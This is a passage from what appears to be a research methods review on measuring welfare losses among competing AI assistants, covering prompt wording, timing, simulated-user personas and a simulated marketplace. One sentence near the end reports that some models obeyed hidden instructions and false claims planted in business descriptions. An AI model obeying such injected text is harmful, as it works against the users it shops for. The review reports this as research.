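- It covered either the agent's own choices or everyone's.
- It reported either the agent's payoff in each round or its regret for not taking the best route.
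- It was either a full transcript, including the agent's earlier answers, or a short summary of all the rounds.

Combining these options gives eight descriptions. The table shows the average number of agents that took the bridge, which would be 18 in equilibrium.

| Feedback and choices shown | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, everyone's choices | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs, own choices | 8.3 | 15.9 |
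| Regret, everyone's choices | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret, own choices | 17.5 | 17.7 |

Showing agents summaries, regret or information about only their own choices each brought play closer to equilibrium, whatever the other two settings were. This lowered welfare, because the equilibrium of this game is bad for everyone. Agents generally earned less with summaries than with transcripts. A study that used only one description could therefore report a large loss from selfish play or a much smaller one, depending on the description.

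In the version without the bridge, moving closer to equilibrium raises welfare. The number of agents on each route swung widely from round to round, even though nearly all the descriptions produced an average of about nine per route, which is the optimal split. In a typical round, the less busy route had about 15% of the agents with full transcripts and about 40% with summaries. A split of 15 to 3 costs drivers 340 on average, 13% more than the optimum, while a split of 11 to 7 costs them 304, or 1% more.

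Agents with full transcripts often seemed to react only to the latest round. One predicted that the others would leave a crowded road, then moved to the road it expected them to choose. This interpretation is tentative because Goodyear and colleagues based it on the final answers of one agent for each description and game.

People appear to be less sensitive to this kind of difference. In another Braess experiment, Gisches and Rapoport found that route choices converged to equilibrium whether players saw everyone's choices and payoffs or only their own payoff.

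For a study of deployed assistants, the best description is the one that most resembles what those assistants would see. Bringing agents close to equilibrium is not reason enough alone to choose a description. Feedback about regret, for example, nearly reveals the answer, since an agent that takes the bridge always reads that its regret was zero. Few real services calculate regret for their users.

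This experiment used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so its numbers are a poor guide to current models. The sensitivity has not gone away, though, since layout affected Claude Haiku 5.5 in the server experiment.

### The same state in different words

The eight histories contained different information, so some of the differences in agents' behavior could be reasonable responses to better or worse evidence. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested the effect of wording more directly in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*.

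The researchers placed 17 agents on a circle, each drifting slowly at its own pace. At each of 100 steps, an agent read where the others were relative to itself and chose to advance, stay or move back. The agents had no goal and no memory. The researchers described the others' positions either in six summary numbers or in a 24-bar histogram, whose bars they labelled by midpoint or by range. They used the same six starting positions for all three descriptions at each step size. The table shows how many of the six runs ended with the agents closely bunched.

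| Model and size of each move | Six numbers | Histogram, midpoints | Histogram, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, small moves | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, large moves | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, small moves | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, large moves | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The same description brought GPT agents together but kept Claude agents apart, so a researcher cannot assume that the best wording for one model will suit another.

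The six numbers leave out some detail that the histograms contain, so the researchers ran a test to separate the effect of wording from that of information. They froze 48 situations and showed each one to GPT repeatedly in every format. The two histograms contained the same data, but about 29% of the responses to one would have had to change to match the responses to the other, compared with 9% when the same format was repeated. In a further test, adding irrelevant text to the six numbers shifted 41% of responses and putting the numbers in a table shifted 15%, compared with 7% when the same version was repeated.

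In these frozen situations, wording alone changed individual choices. The results do not show whether it changes the behavior of a whole population, because each agent's move alters what the others see next, which can cancel a small difference or magnify it. The experiment also did not measure welfare, since the agents had no goals and so gained nothing from bunching together.

### Acting at once or in turn

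Designers must also decide when each agent acts. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) studies this with the dining philosophers problem, a classic computer science exercise. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, nobody can get a second one. This is a deadlock, in which every agent waits for something that another agent holds.

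The researchers ran 20 or 30 episodes for each model, with no messages between agents, and added a control that chose its actions at random.

| Agent | Deadlocks, acting at once | Deadlocks, acting in turn | Meals per step, acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 0.15 |
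| Random choice | 13% | 0% | 0.30 |

Taking turns usually prevents deadlock because each philosopher can see which forks the previous ones have taken. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception. Its agents spent about 36% of their actions waiting, and many episodes ran out of time, which also counted as deadlock.

The last column matters more for welfare than the first. When acting simultaneously, groups of Opus agents deadlocked about four times as often as groups of random agents but ate 50% more meals. Ranking the groups by deadlocks alone would have wrongly placed the random agents higher on welfare.

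Instructions mattered as much as timing. Hasan and BusiReddyGari changed them for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with all agents acting at once:

| Instructions | Deadlocks | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only, no goal | 100% | 0 |
| Default: avoid deadlock, maximise the group's meals and share them fairly | 90% | 0.15 |
| Default, plus advice to predict what neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Default, plus advice to wait a turn or two sometimes | 0% | 0.28 |
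| Even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first, odd-numbered ones the left | 0% | 0.73 |

Two of these instructions eliminated deadlock, but groups ate more than twice as much with the odd–even rule as with the advice to wait. Three rounds of messages before each action also eliminated deadlock, but with only one round the deadlock rate was 87%.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate. Their evidence clearly shows that the protocol matters, but it doesn't rule out an effect of capability. Under the same default protocol, the deadlock rate ranged from 25% to 90% across models, and they tested the alternative instructions on only one model.

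The default instructions also gave all the philosophers a shared goal, so the deadlocks are failures to coordinate. To measure the welfare lost when each agent serves only its own user, a researcher would need to add a version in which each philosopher tries to maximise its own meals.

### Memory, messages and clocks

More memory can raise welfare, lower it or leave it unchanged. For Gemini 2.5 Flash in the philosophers' game, remembering three or five past steps made no detectable difference. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects in four social dilemmas that two or three agents played for up to 500 rounds. The study tested seven open models and varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from 0 to 80. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 95% or higher.

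Some of the declines were severe. In a game where players gain by trusting each other, Google's Gemma 3 12B cooperated 51% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 10% when it could see 80. Its reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19. Much of the cooperation returned when the researchers replaced the real history with an invented record of cooperation of the same length, so the length of the text was not the whole cause.

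Giving agents a little memory can raise or lower cooperation compared with giving them none. Models in that study often cooperated least when they could see no history, but in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), even a minimal memory sharply reduced cooperation among Gemini 2.0 Flash agents that moved around and played against their neighbours.

Agents with memory can also be affected by the order of the rounds. In *When Machines Meet Each Other*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) had 50 GPT-5 agents predict how many of them would join an activity at various prices. Agents that remembered a steady rise or fall in price made predictions that were less scattered and closer to equilibrium. Predictions did not improve in this way when prices swung up and down. A researcher who tests several prices in one continuous run may therefore be measuring the effect of the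 order of the prices. Starting a new population for each price avoids this problem.

Agents in workplace simulations also send messages and take different amounts of time to act. Paliskara and colleagues handled timing differently in each environment. In the environment where agents share a queue for merging code, every agent takes one turn per round, in an order reshuffled each round, and the clock then advances five minutes. In group bookings, all agents run at once in real time, so slow responses can affect the outcome, and an agent can confirm an order before reading a message already sent to it.

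All agents in the token-budget environment share one simulated clock, and an agent that asks to wait can move it forward by up to an hour. The optimal plan starts every job within the first 25 minutes, so one agent's wait could put the optimum out of reach before some of the others have acted. This is more likely in a large team. Consistent with this, later starts were associated with lower scores in larger teams. Some of the loss may therefore come from the clock rather than the agents' behaviour. Giving each agent one turn before the clock moves would test this.

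### Checking a loss before reporting it

A researcher who finds a loss should change the wording and timing to see whether it persists. The changes should be ones a real service might make, such as a different layout, a shorter history or a random order of turns. Even a single sentence can matter. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), one extra warning moved agents from a nearly even split between two identical roads to about 96% on the same road.

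Testing every version in full can be too expensive. Running eight descriptions of each of the 74 workplace scenarios once with Claude Opus 5 would take about 27 billion tokens. Replaying frozen situations is a cheaper first step. Ezaki and colleagues needed 4,608 model calls for their main GPT replay, compared with 122,400 for the GPT populations on the circle. If agents choose differently when the wording changes, the researcher should rerun the whole population with both versions. If the losses then differ, the study should report the range and take its main figure from the version closest to real use.

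Researchers can also check the environment with rule-based agents, which follow a fixed program instead of a language model and so cannot be affected by wording. If these agents' results change between two versions meant to differ only in their text, the researcher has changed the rules by accident. Ezaki and colleagues ran a similar check in which the agents' moves had no effect, and the populations followed identical paths under all three descriptions.

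Running rule-based agents also helps show how hard the setting is. Goodyear and colleagues ran two standard learning programs in the game with the bridge. One received the cost of every route, and the other received only the cost of the route it took. With either program, an average of about 14 drivers used the bridge, close to the human result. Fewer than five did when the drivers were GPT-4o agents given full transcripts of everyone's choices and their own payoffs, so the rules of the game alone cannot explain those agents' behaviour.

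Such a control is fair only if it has the same information as the language-model agents, as in the calendar benchmark by Zou and colleagues. Researchers also need to publish its settings, because they affect the result. Goodyear and colleagues, for example, rescaled the payoffs so that their learning programs would settle within 40 rounds.

Researchers should publish their prompts word for word, along with the rules for turns, clocks and messages. Hasan and BusiReddyGari printed all nine of their prompt templates and released a log of every model call. Readers can therefore see that the philosopher agents had a shared goal, which they could not tell from the deadlock rates alone.

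## Giving simulated users realistic preferences

A researcher simulating competing assistants can run the same model with the same tools that a company has deployed. But the user each assistant acts for is usually invented, and is only a persona, a text describing someone's traits, preferences and budget.

The assistant has to behave like the deployed product, whether or not that resembles a person, while the simulated user has to resemble a person only in what reaches the assistant: what the user wants, how they word a request, and when they step in or switch to another service. If a deployed assistant politely gives up its place in a queue of its own accord, that is a finding about the product. But if it does so because the simulated user told it to let others go first, and few real users would, the simulation is flawed because it understates the competition.

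### Two venues, ten users

Suppose ten users want to go out on the same evening, and there are two venues with five places each. Each assistant asks for a place at its user's preferred venue, and anyone who doesn't get in stays at home. If all ten users prefer the same venue, five get in. If each user is independently equally likely to prefer either venue, and K users prefer the first, then 10 − |K − 5| get in. On average, |K − 5| is 1.23, so about 8.8 users get in. The same assistants therefore show a loss of 50% in the first population and 12% in the second.

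These percentages apply only if users like the second venue as much as their favourite. If a place there is worth a fraction v of a place at the favourite, ten users with the same favourite could get at most 5 + 5v in total, and the loss is v/(1 + v). This is 50% when v is 1, 33% when v is a half, and zero when nobody wants the second venue. If a persona includes a favourite but not the strength of the preference, the researcher has to make up v.

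Varied personas change what users want, but they do not make assistants better at choosing differently from one another. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) tested this by telling 14 models that they were playing for people with particular characteristics, using 50 personas. The models still did significantly worse than humans in the games that required players to make different choices.

### Ways to build a persona

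The easiest method is to invent the traits, as with the customers in the simulated restaurant marketplace. But the researcher's choice of traits may then determine the result. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), three agents competed for a resource with room for one. They overloaded it in 25% of rounds when all three had a risk-averse personality, and in 89% with a different personality prompt.

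Demographic sampling draws traits such as age, sex and region in the proportions found in a real population. This gets the mix of groups right, but the model still has to predict what each group wants. It can often predict the direction of differences between groups. A system described in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), which needs no interviews, scored 84% on this, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics.

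Interviews and surveys replace some guesses about users with real people's answers about themselves. A persona built from one person's answers is often called a digital twin. Collecting the answers is the main cost. In the largest interview study, each participant received $60 for a two-hour interview and a set of surveys, while simulating one participant from the transcript cost $0.72.

A researcher who has records of people's real choices, such as their rankings of venues or their spending limits, can give these to the assistant as instructions instead of generating preferences with a model. But people's choices also reflect the conditions they faced. Someone who always books the quieter venue may prefer the busy one but have given up on getting in.

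Logs of earlier sessions with an assistant have a similar weakness, because a profile built from them can turn a user's annoyance with a bad agent into a permanent trait. The simulated user then keeps complaining even when a new agent does the job properly. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this fault, among others, in profiles built from real sessions in which people worked with agents on apps, games and other projects.

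### Tests against real people

*Pay What LLM Wants* (Choi, Park et al., 2025) tested personas on spending decisions. The data came from 522 Koreans in their thirties, who had answered 65 questions about their background, education and cultural tastes. They had also said whether they would attend an exhibition and a concert at the regular price, whether they would attend if they could name their own price, and how much they would pay. GPT-4o and two open models then answered as each person.

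No model predicted every answer correctly for more than 5% of participants, though this is a harsh test because a guess slightly off the stated price counts as wrong. The models did better on group tendencies. When they worked from their own earlier answers, they got the direction of a trait's influence right for 55% to 66% of traits, compared with about half for guessing. When they were given the participant's real earlier answers, this rose to 72% to 86%. Rewriting the questionnaire as a life story did not improve overall accuracy.

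The simulated prices also bunched at a few amounts, while the human ones were spread out. This could badly distort a simulated market. Suppose real users' spending limits are spread evenly between $10 and $30, but every simulated user's limit is $20. If the price rises from $19 to $21, the share willing to buy falls from 55% to 45% among real users, but from 100% to zero among simulated ones.

The interview study is Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which the researchers have since updated with Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spoke to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. The participants also filled in surveys and played five economic games for real money, and did both again two weeks later. The researchers then compared simulations that had different information about each person, but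 not the answers the simulations were meant to predict.

| Information about the person | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 0.27 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| None: same prediction for everyone | 59.3% | 0.28 |
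| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The baseline predicts the same response for everyone, using the most common answer in the surveys and the average choice in the games. On the survey questions, demographic personas barely beat this baseline, while interview-based personas closed about half of the remaining gap to how consistently people repeat their own answers. In the games, where players decide how much to share, trust or contribute, none of the personas did clearly better than predicting the average choice. A study of shared resources depends on choices like these, so good results on opinion surveys are weak evidence that its personas are realistic.

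Digital twins did less well on new topics. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared twins built from people's answers to over 500 questions with the same people in 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes. The twins' accuracy was 0.748 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.746 for demographic personas and 0.734 for a model told nothing about the person. For a typical outcome, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20. The twins' average answer was about as far from the human average as one would expect from averaging ten people's answers.

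Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) explain in *Item-Mean Surrogates* how a model can seem fairly accurate while capturing little about individuals. Most people's answers to a question are fairly close to the average answer, so a model can score well by predicting the average. In all four datasets they examined, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the personas. In a dataset where people answered twice, 61% of the variation around the average was stable over time, so it was not just noise, but the model's predictions accounted for about 5% of the variation.

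A welfare study can sometimes tolerate this failure. If two users in the venue example swap preferences, different people may get in, but the number stays the same, because the total depends on how preferences are distributed, not on who holds them. Individual accuracy matters when the study reports who loses, or when several traits interact. For example, giving places to the highest bidder works well if the people who most want to go also have the most to spend. A simulation can misjudge that rule even if its budgets and preferences are each distributed correctly, because it may assign them to users in the wrong combinations.

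### Caricature and missing variation

Two students of the same age in the same city often want different things, but simulated users given their personas are less likely to. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured this by building 14,000 personas from participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as these people. The traits in the personas explained 19% of the variance in the real answers. In the models' answers, the variance explained by the traits equalled 62% of the total human variance for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini. The models caricatured people by turning loose tendencies into near-rules.

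Checking the overall variance could miss this. The traits explained 70% of the variance in Gemini's answers, which implies that Gemini's total variance was 89% of the human total, which looks close. But the variation left over among simulated people with the same traits was only about a third of the human amount, and for GPT-5-mini it was about a fifth. Asking the model the same question again does not restore the missing variation, because the variation between repeated answers was only 12% of the leftover human variation.

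Caricature can push a measured loss in either direction, depending on who is in the population. Suppose 70% of students prefer one venue and 70% of retirees prefer the other. A caricature gives every student and every retiree the typical preference of their group. With the venues above, the losses are:

| Population | Real preferences | Caricatured preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Ten students | 21% | 50% |
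| Five students and five retirees | 11% | 0% |

Caricaturing simulated users' preferences creates crowding among similar users that would not happen in reality. It can also hide real crowding in a mixed population by separating the groups too neatly.

A model can also make different groups of simulated users choose the same option. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026), 40 personas each picked one option in various scenarios, and on average 69% picked the most popular one. When asked directly how a population would divide, the model put 36% on the most popular option. If that option were a venue with room for only 36% of users, the personas' choices would leave about a third of all users without a place. The 36% is the model's own estimate, not human data, so the comparison shows that the method of asking affects the answer, but it doesn't show which answer is right.

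### Agreeable users

Language models often act more kindly than the people they are meant to represent. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of strategic games, found that models were mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than humans. In one of the older studies it covers, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of prisoner's dilemmas, while people cooperated in 37%. In social dilemmas like this one, extra cooperation makes the measured loss too small, while playing closer to equilibrium makes it too large.

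In the games in the study by Park and colleagues, one model made both errors. In the prisoner's dilemma, 64% of people cooperated, compared with 98% of demographic personas and 70% of personas built from interviews and surveys. In the public goods game, people contributed 74% of their money on average, but the personas built from interviews and surveys contributed only 56%. Every dollar contributed adds the same amount to the group's total, so the real players missed 26% of the possible gain and the simulated ones missed 44%. When Claude had no information about the person, it always cooperated in the first game and contributed half in the second, and the personas' contributions stayed close to that half. A researcher therefore needs to know the model's default in the particular setting. Someone who assumed that models are generally generous would have expected the personas to contribute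 too much in the public goods game.

Agreeable users also make an assistant's job easier. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing customers in 165 airline and retail tasks with 31 simulated users of the same customer-service agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated customers tended to give all the details at the start and rarely pushed back. GPT-4o, one of the simulated customers, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. In a simulation of competing assistants, such users would hide losses from misunderstandings and mistakes.

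Too much patience can have the opposite effect on crowding, because a patient simulated user stays in the queue when a real user might abandon a slow service and free capacity for everyone else. When GPT-5.1 filled in the customers' questionnaires, it overstated how willing they were to use the agent again by 0.83 points on a scale with at most five options. If a study uses such ratings to decide when users switch, too few will switch, and if it counts the ratings as welfare, it will also miss some of the users' dissatisfaction. The digital twins in *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) also expressed much less distrust of the health care system than real people did.

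Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that changing only the model behind the simulated user shifted an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users were least reliable as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A study could therefore measure the average welfare loss accurately and still understate the loss for these groups.

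Logs from deployed assistants are a better guide to when people step in. In Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often when something looks wrong. A simulated population should therefore include both new and experienced users. Programmers may not be typical, though, and someone whose assistant books restaurants may supervise it much less.

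### When comparisons survive biased personas

Many researchers care less about the exact loss than about which coordination mechanism reduces it most. They can argue that biased personas affect every mechanism in the same way, so the ranking is correct even if the measured losses are wrong.

Park and colleagues also simulated five published experiments, and the results give some support for this. With personas built from interviews and surveys, the simulated effect sizes had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ones, but they were typically 4.9 times too large. With demographic personas, they were typically 8.2 times too large, and in one experiment the simulation produced a significant effect where people showed none. A ranking may therefore be right even if the real benefit is several times smaller than estimated, or does not exist.

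The venue example shows when a ranking can reverse. Let a place at the less-preferred venue be worth half as much as one at the favourite, and compare the average total welfare under three mechanisms:

| Mechanism | All prefer the same venue | Each equally likely to prefer either |
|---|---|---|
| Users ask for their favourite | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| Users ask for their favourite, and those who miss out get a free place at the other | 7.5 | 9.4 |
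| An organiser sends five users to each venue without asking | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Offering the free places helps in both populations, so a study would recommend it even with badly biased personas. Assigning users without asking is better than letting them choose if they all want the same thing, and worse if their tastes vary. A researcher whose personas were too alike would wrongly recommend assigning users without asking.

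The ranking is reliable if one mechanism is better for any plausible set of preferences, or if the bias shifts all the results by about the same amount. It cannot be relied on when the mechanism works through behaviour that the personas get wrong. For example, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated much more when they kept the same partner than when partners changed. Most of the small open models it tested either cooperated at a high rate in both conditions or cooperated more when partners changed. A simulation with these models would fail to show the benefit of keeping partners together, or would even make it look harmful.

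Using the same personas under every mechanism is necessary but does not solve this problem. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), for example, uses the same procedure to generate personas whether or not agents can see how popular each song is. This prevents differences between the populations from being mistaken for an effect of the popularity counts, but it cannot show that people would respond to the counts as the personas did.

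A theoretical result has the same limit. *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (Kang, 2025) considers a method that someone improves by repeatedly submitting versions for scoring. It proves that replacing human judges with personas is equivalent to moving the test to another population, such as from New York to Jakarta, if each submission returns only an overall score and that score depends only on what was submitted. This makes personas a fair test bed, but a mechanism that works best in Jakarta may not work best in New York.

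### Checks on the personas

Researchers should compare both the average and the spread of simulated preferences with human data, overall and within groups. Matching a group total is not enough, since simulated populations in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) could reproduce human levels of cooperation even though individual agents varied less than people, or in different ways. A realistic spread also does not show that a model captures individual differences. When the researchers behind one dataset examined by Ahn and colleagues trained a model on people's earlier answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model became worse at predicting what was distinctive about each person's answers.

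The data used to check simulated users must be separate from the data used to build them. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia and Sharma (2026) built personas from people's survey answers before 2023 and tested them on the same people's later answers. The personas did best on questions where people mostly agree and worst on rare or subjective answers, so a check that uses only easy questions will overstate their accuracy. If researchers train or adjust a model on human answers, they should test it against answers from other people.

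The same test should include simpler methods. Park and colleagues trained a standard statistical model on 200 people's answers to the question being predicted, along with their other survey answers and demographics. It correctly predicted new people's answers 69.8% of the time, about as often as the simulations based on two-hour interviews. A researcher who needs only a few preferences, such as which venue people like and how long they will wait, may do better to ask 200 people directly.

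Checks on behaviour during a conversation also need to be tested. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as changing a user's goal or making the user accept broken work. Three earlier sets of measures detected only five or six of the ten, and their combined scores were even higher for users who accepted broken work. Adding a known fault to some personas is an easy way to find out whether a check detects it.

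Finally, the researcher should rerun the simulation with newly drawn preferences. When each of the ten users is equally likely to prefer either venue, a quarter of populations split evenly and lose nothing, while 11% lose three places or more. Repeating the simulation with the same ten personas would not show this variation. Where possible, the researcher should draw the new preferences from real people's answers, because asking the model again adds too little variety. Drawing each person's answers together keeps budgets, deadlines and tastes in realistic combinations.

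Without such data, a researcher can still vary the most important assumption and report the range of results. The expected loss is 12% if a user has a 50% chance of preferring the more popular venue, 21% if the chance is 70%, and 50% if it is 100%.

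## Measuring consumer welfare in a simulated marketplace

Consumer welfare is the sum of all buyers' consumer surplus. It is the main measure in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft released in October 2025. Up to a hundred assistants shop there at once, but they do not compete for stock, so the results mainly reflect how well each one shops.

### From search to payment

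Each customer has an assistant, and each business has an agent. The assistant first searches for businesses and receives their names and short descriptions. It then messages businesses to ask about details the descriptions leave out, such as prices or parking. A business's agent can reply and send a proposal that lists items, quantities and prices. The assistant completes the purchase by paying for a proposal. Business agents cannot look for customers, so the assistant always makes first contact.

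The two invented datasets cover Mexican restaurants and home-improvement contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. For each customer, the researchers created three businesses that sell all the items the customer wants, at prices drawn separately for each business. Only some of the three have the right amenities. The smaller market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

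### Scoring a purchase

The customer's utility from a purchase is

value × fit − price.

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of what the customer wants, so a customer who pays the average price for the right meal gains as much as the restaurant receives.

One of the invented customers, Alice Babel, wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Suppose the plate costs $11 on average, which makes the right meal worth $22 to her, and that three restaurants sell it:

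| Restaurant | Price | Amenities | Alice's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $9 | No live music | −$9 |
| B | $10 | Both | $12 |
| C | $12 | Both | $10 |

Choosing A over B saves Alice a dollar but leaves her $21 worse off overall. Staying at home, which scores zero, would be better than choosing A. At the average price, a restaurant with a chance q of being a fit gives an expected utility of 22q − 11, so if her assistant has not checked the restaurant's amenities, it should pay that price only if q is above 50%.

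The size of the reported loss depends on these assumptions. Choosing C over B costs Alice $2, or 17% of the best possible utility of $12. If value were set at one and a half times the average price, the best possible utility would be $6.50, and the same $2 would be a 31% loss. The all-or-nothing rule is also harsh. If Alice would still value the meal at $15 without the music, she would gain $6 from restaurant A.

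### Locating the loss

Bansal and colleagues compared the assistants with four simple rules that involve no language model. The rules differ in what they take into account:

| Rule | Alice's expected utility |
|---|---|
| Random restaurant with the right menu | $4.33 |
| Cheapest restaurant with the right menu | −$9 |
| Random restaurant with the right menu and amenities | $11 |
| Cheapest restaurant with the right menu and amenities (the optimum) | $12 |

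Comparing the optimum with the cheapest restaurant with the right menu gives the value of knowing the amenities, which is $21 for Alice. Comparing the optimum with a random restaurant that meets all her requirements gives the value of knowing the prices, which is $1.

The assistants shopped under two conditions. With "perfect search", they started with the three businesses that best matched the request. With "lexical search", they wrote their own queries and paged through results that the marketplace matched by menu item. The difference in welfare between these conditions is the loss from poor search.

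Any remaining gap between perfect search and the optimum comes from not asking the right questions or not choosing the best offer. Telling these causes apart requires the logs, because the totals combine them. If Alice's assistant bought from C without ever asking B for a price, it lacked information, whereas if it had both offers, it chose badly.

### What the assistants achieved

With perfect search, some models came close to the optimum. Bansal and colleagues name GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in their paper, and GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and two versions of Claude Sonnet in their summary for Microsoft's website. With lexical search, the proprietary models beat both rules that ignore amenities, so they must have learned something useful from their conversations. As a group, though, they did not beat random choice among the businesses that met every requirement.

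One open model, Qwen3-14b, did badly under both conditions because it often stopped before paying, confused its role with others', or bought from several businesses without comparing them. A low score from such a model is therefore not evidence about the market's search tool.

The researchers then varied the maximum number of search results from 3 to 100. Welfare fell for every model in this test. The shares below use rounded totals from Microsoft's summary, in which the optimal welfare for the 100 restaurant customers is about $2,200.

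| Model | Share of optimum, 3 results | Share of optimum, 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 91% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 66% |

The paper gives exact declines in consumer welfare of 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Sonnet 4. The summary's text gives GPT-5's final total as $1,400, but its chart shows about $1,100, which matches the 44% decline.

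Which model looked best depended on the length of the results list. GPT-5 led when the list had 3 results but fell behind GPT-4o when it had 100, so researchers who tested only one length could have recommended either model.

Longer lists should not harm a competent assistant, because it can ignore everything after the third result. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini was the clearest exception. Its messages rose from about 5 per customer to more than 110, yet its customers' welfare still fell. Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted. Bansal and colleagues suggest that talking to unsuitable businesses makes an early poor proposal more likely, and that assistants tend to accept early proposals.

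### The first proposal

A separate test supports the second half of that explanation. Models that completed purchases chose the first of three proposals 60% to 100% of the time. Not every model gave the first business to respond the 10- to 30-fold advantage that Bansal and colleagues describe. When choosing among contractors, GPT-4.1 picked the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

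The ratios are also fragile because each published rate probably rests on only 15 choices, since the rates are all multiples of one fifteenth. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first restaurant proposal 93.3% of the time and the third 6.7%, which would be fourteen purchases against one. If that one purchase had gone to another proposal, the ratio would have been infinite. The finding that assistants favour the first proposal is therefore much more secure than any estimate of how strongly they favour it.

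How much customers lose depends on whether the assistant checks a proposal before accepting it. Suppose Alice's three restaurants are equally likely to respond first. An assistant that accepts the first proposal that meets her requirements gets her $11 on average, $1 below the optimum, while one that accepts the first proposal without checking it gets her $4.33 on average.

If assistants buy from whoever answers first, businesses gain more by answering faster than by cutting prices or improving their food. Bansal and colleagues raise this possibility, but the simulated businesses did not learn from past sales, so the simulation could not show whether they would start to favor speed over price and quality.

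The researchers also tested false claims and hidden instructions in business descriptions, which some models largely resisted and others obeyed.

### Evidence from newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current assistants. The closest evidence from newer models is *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), in which 28 models chose between hotels in 3,600 tasks, each repeated with the options in a different order. Five small models picked the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, did not simply follow the order.

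This doesn't show whether newer assistants wait for a second proposal. A list presents all the options at once, but an assistant that waits in the marketplace must put off a purchase it could make immediately. Microsoft published the marketplace's code, so researchers can test directly whether newer models wait by running it with them and delaying the best offer.

Kireyev's results also show a weakness in the utility formula, which ignores quality beyond the user's requirements. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked hotels at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. If every hotel met the requirements, the formula would count the extra $146 as a loss, even though some of it paid for better hotels.

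A researcher would need to know how much each user values quality to score these bookings fairly. GPT-5.4 chose as if one extra point on a ten-point review scale were worth $107 a night, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano chose as if it were worth $500. For a user who would pay $200 a night for that point, GPT-5.4 gives up too much quality and GPT-5.4 Nano spends too much on it.

### Lost value and overpayment

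Some of the welfare that customers lose goes to the businesses. Let V be the value of the right purchase, F the fit, P the price the customer paid and P* the lowest price that would have met all the requirements. For a customer who makes at most one purchase, the loss compared with the optimum is

(V − P*) − (VF − P) = V(1 − F) + (P − P*).

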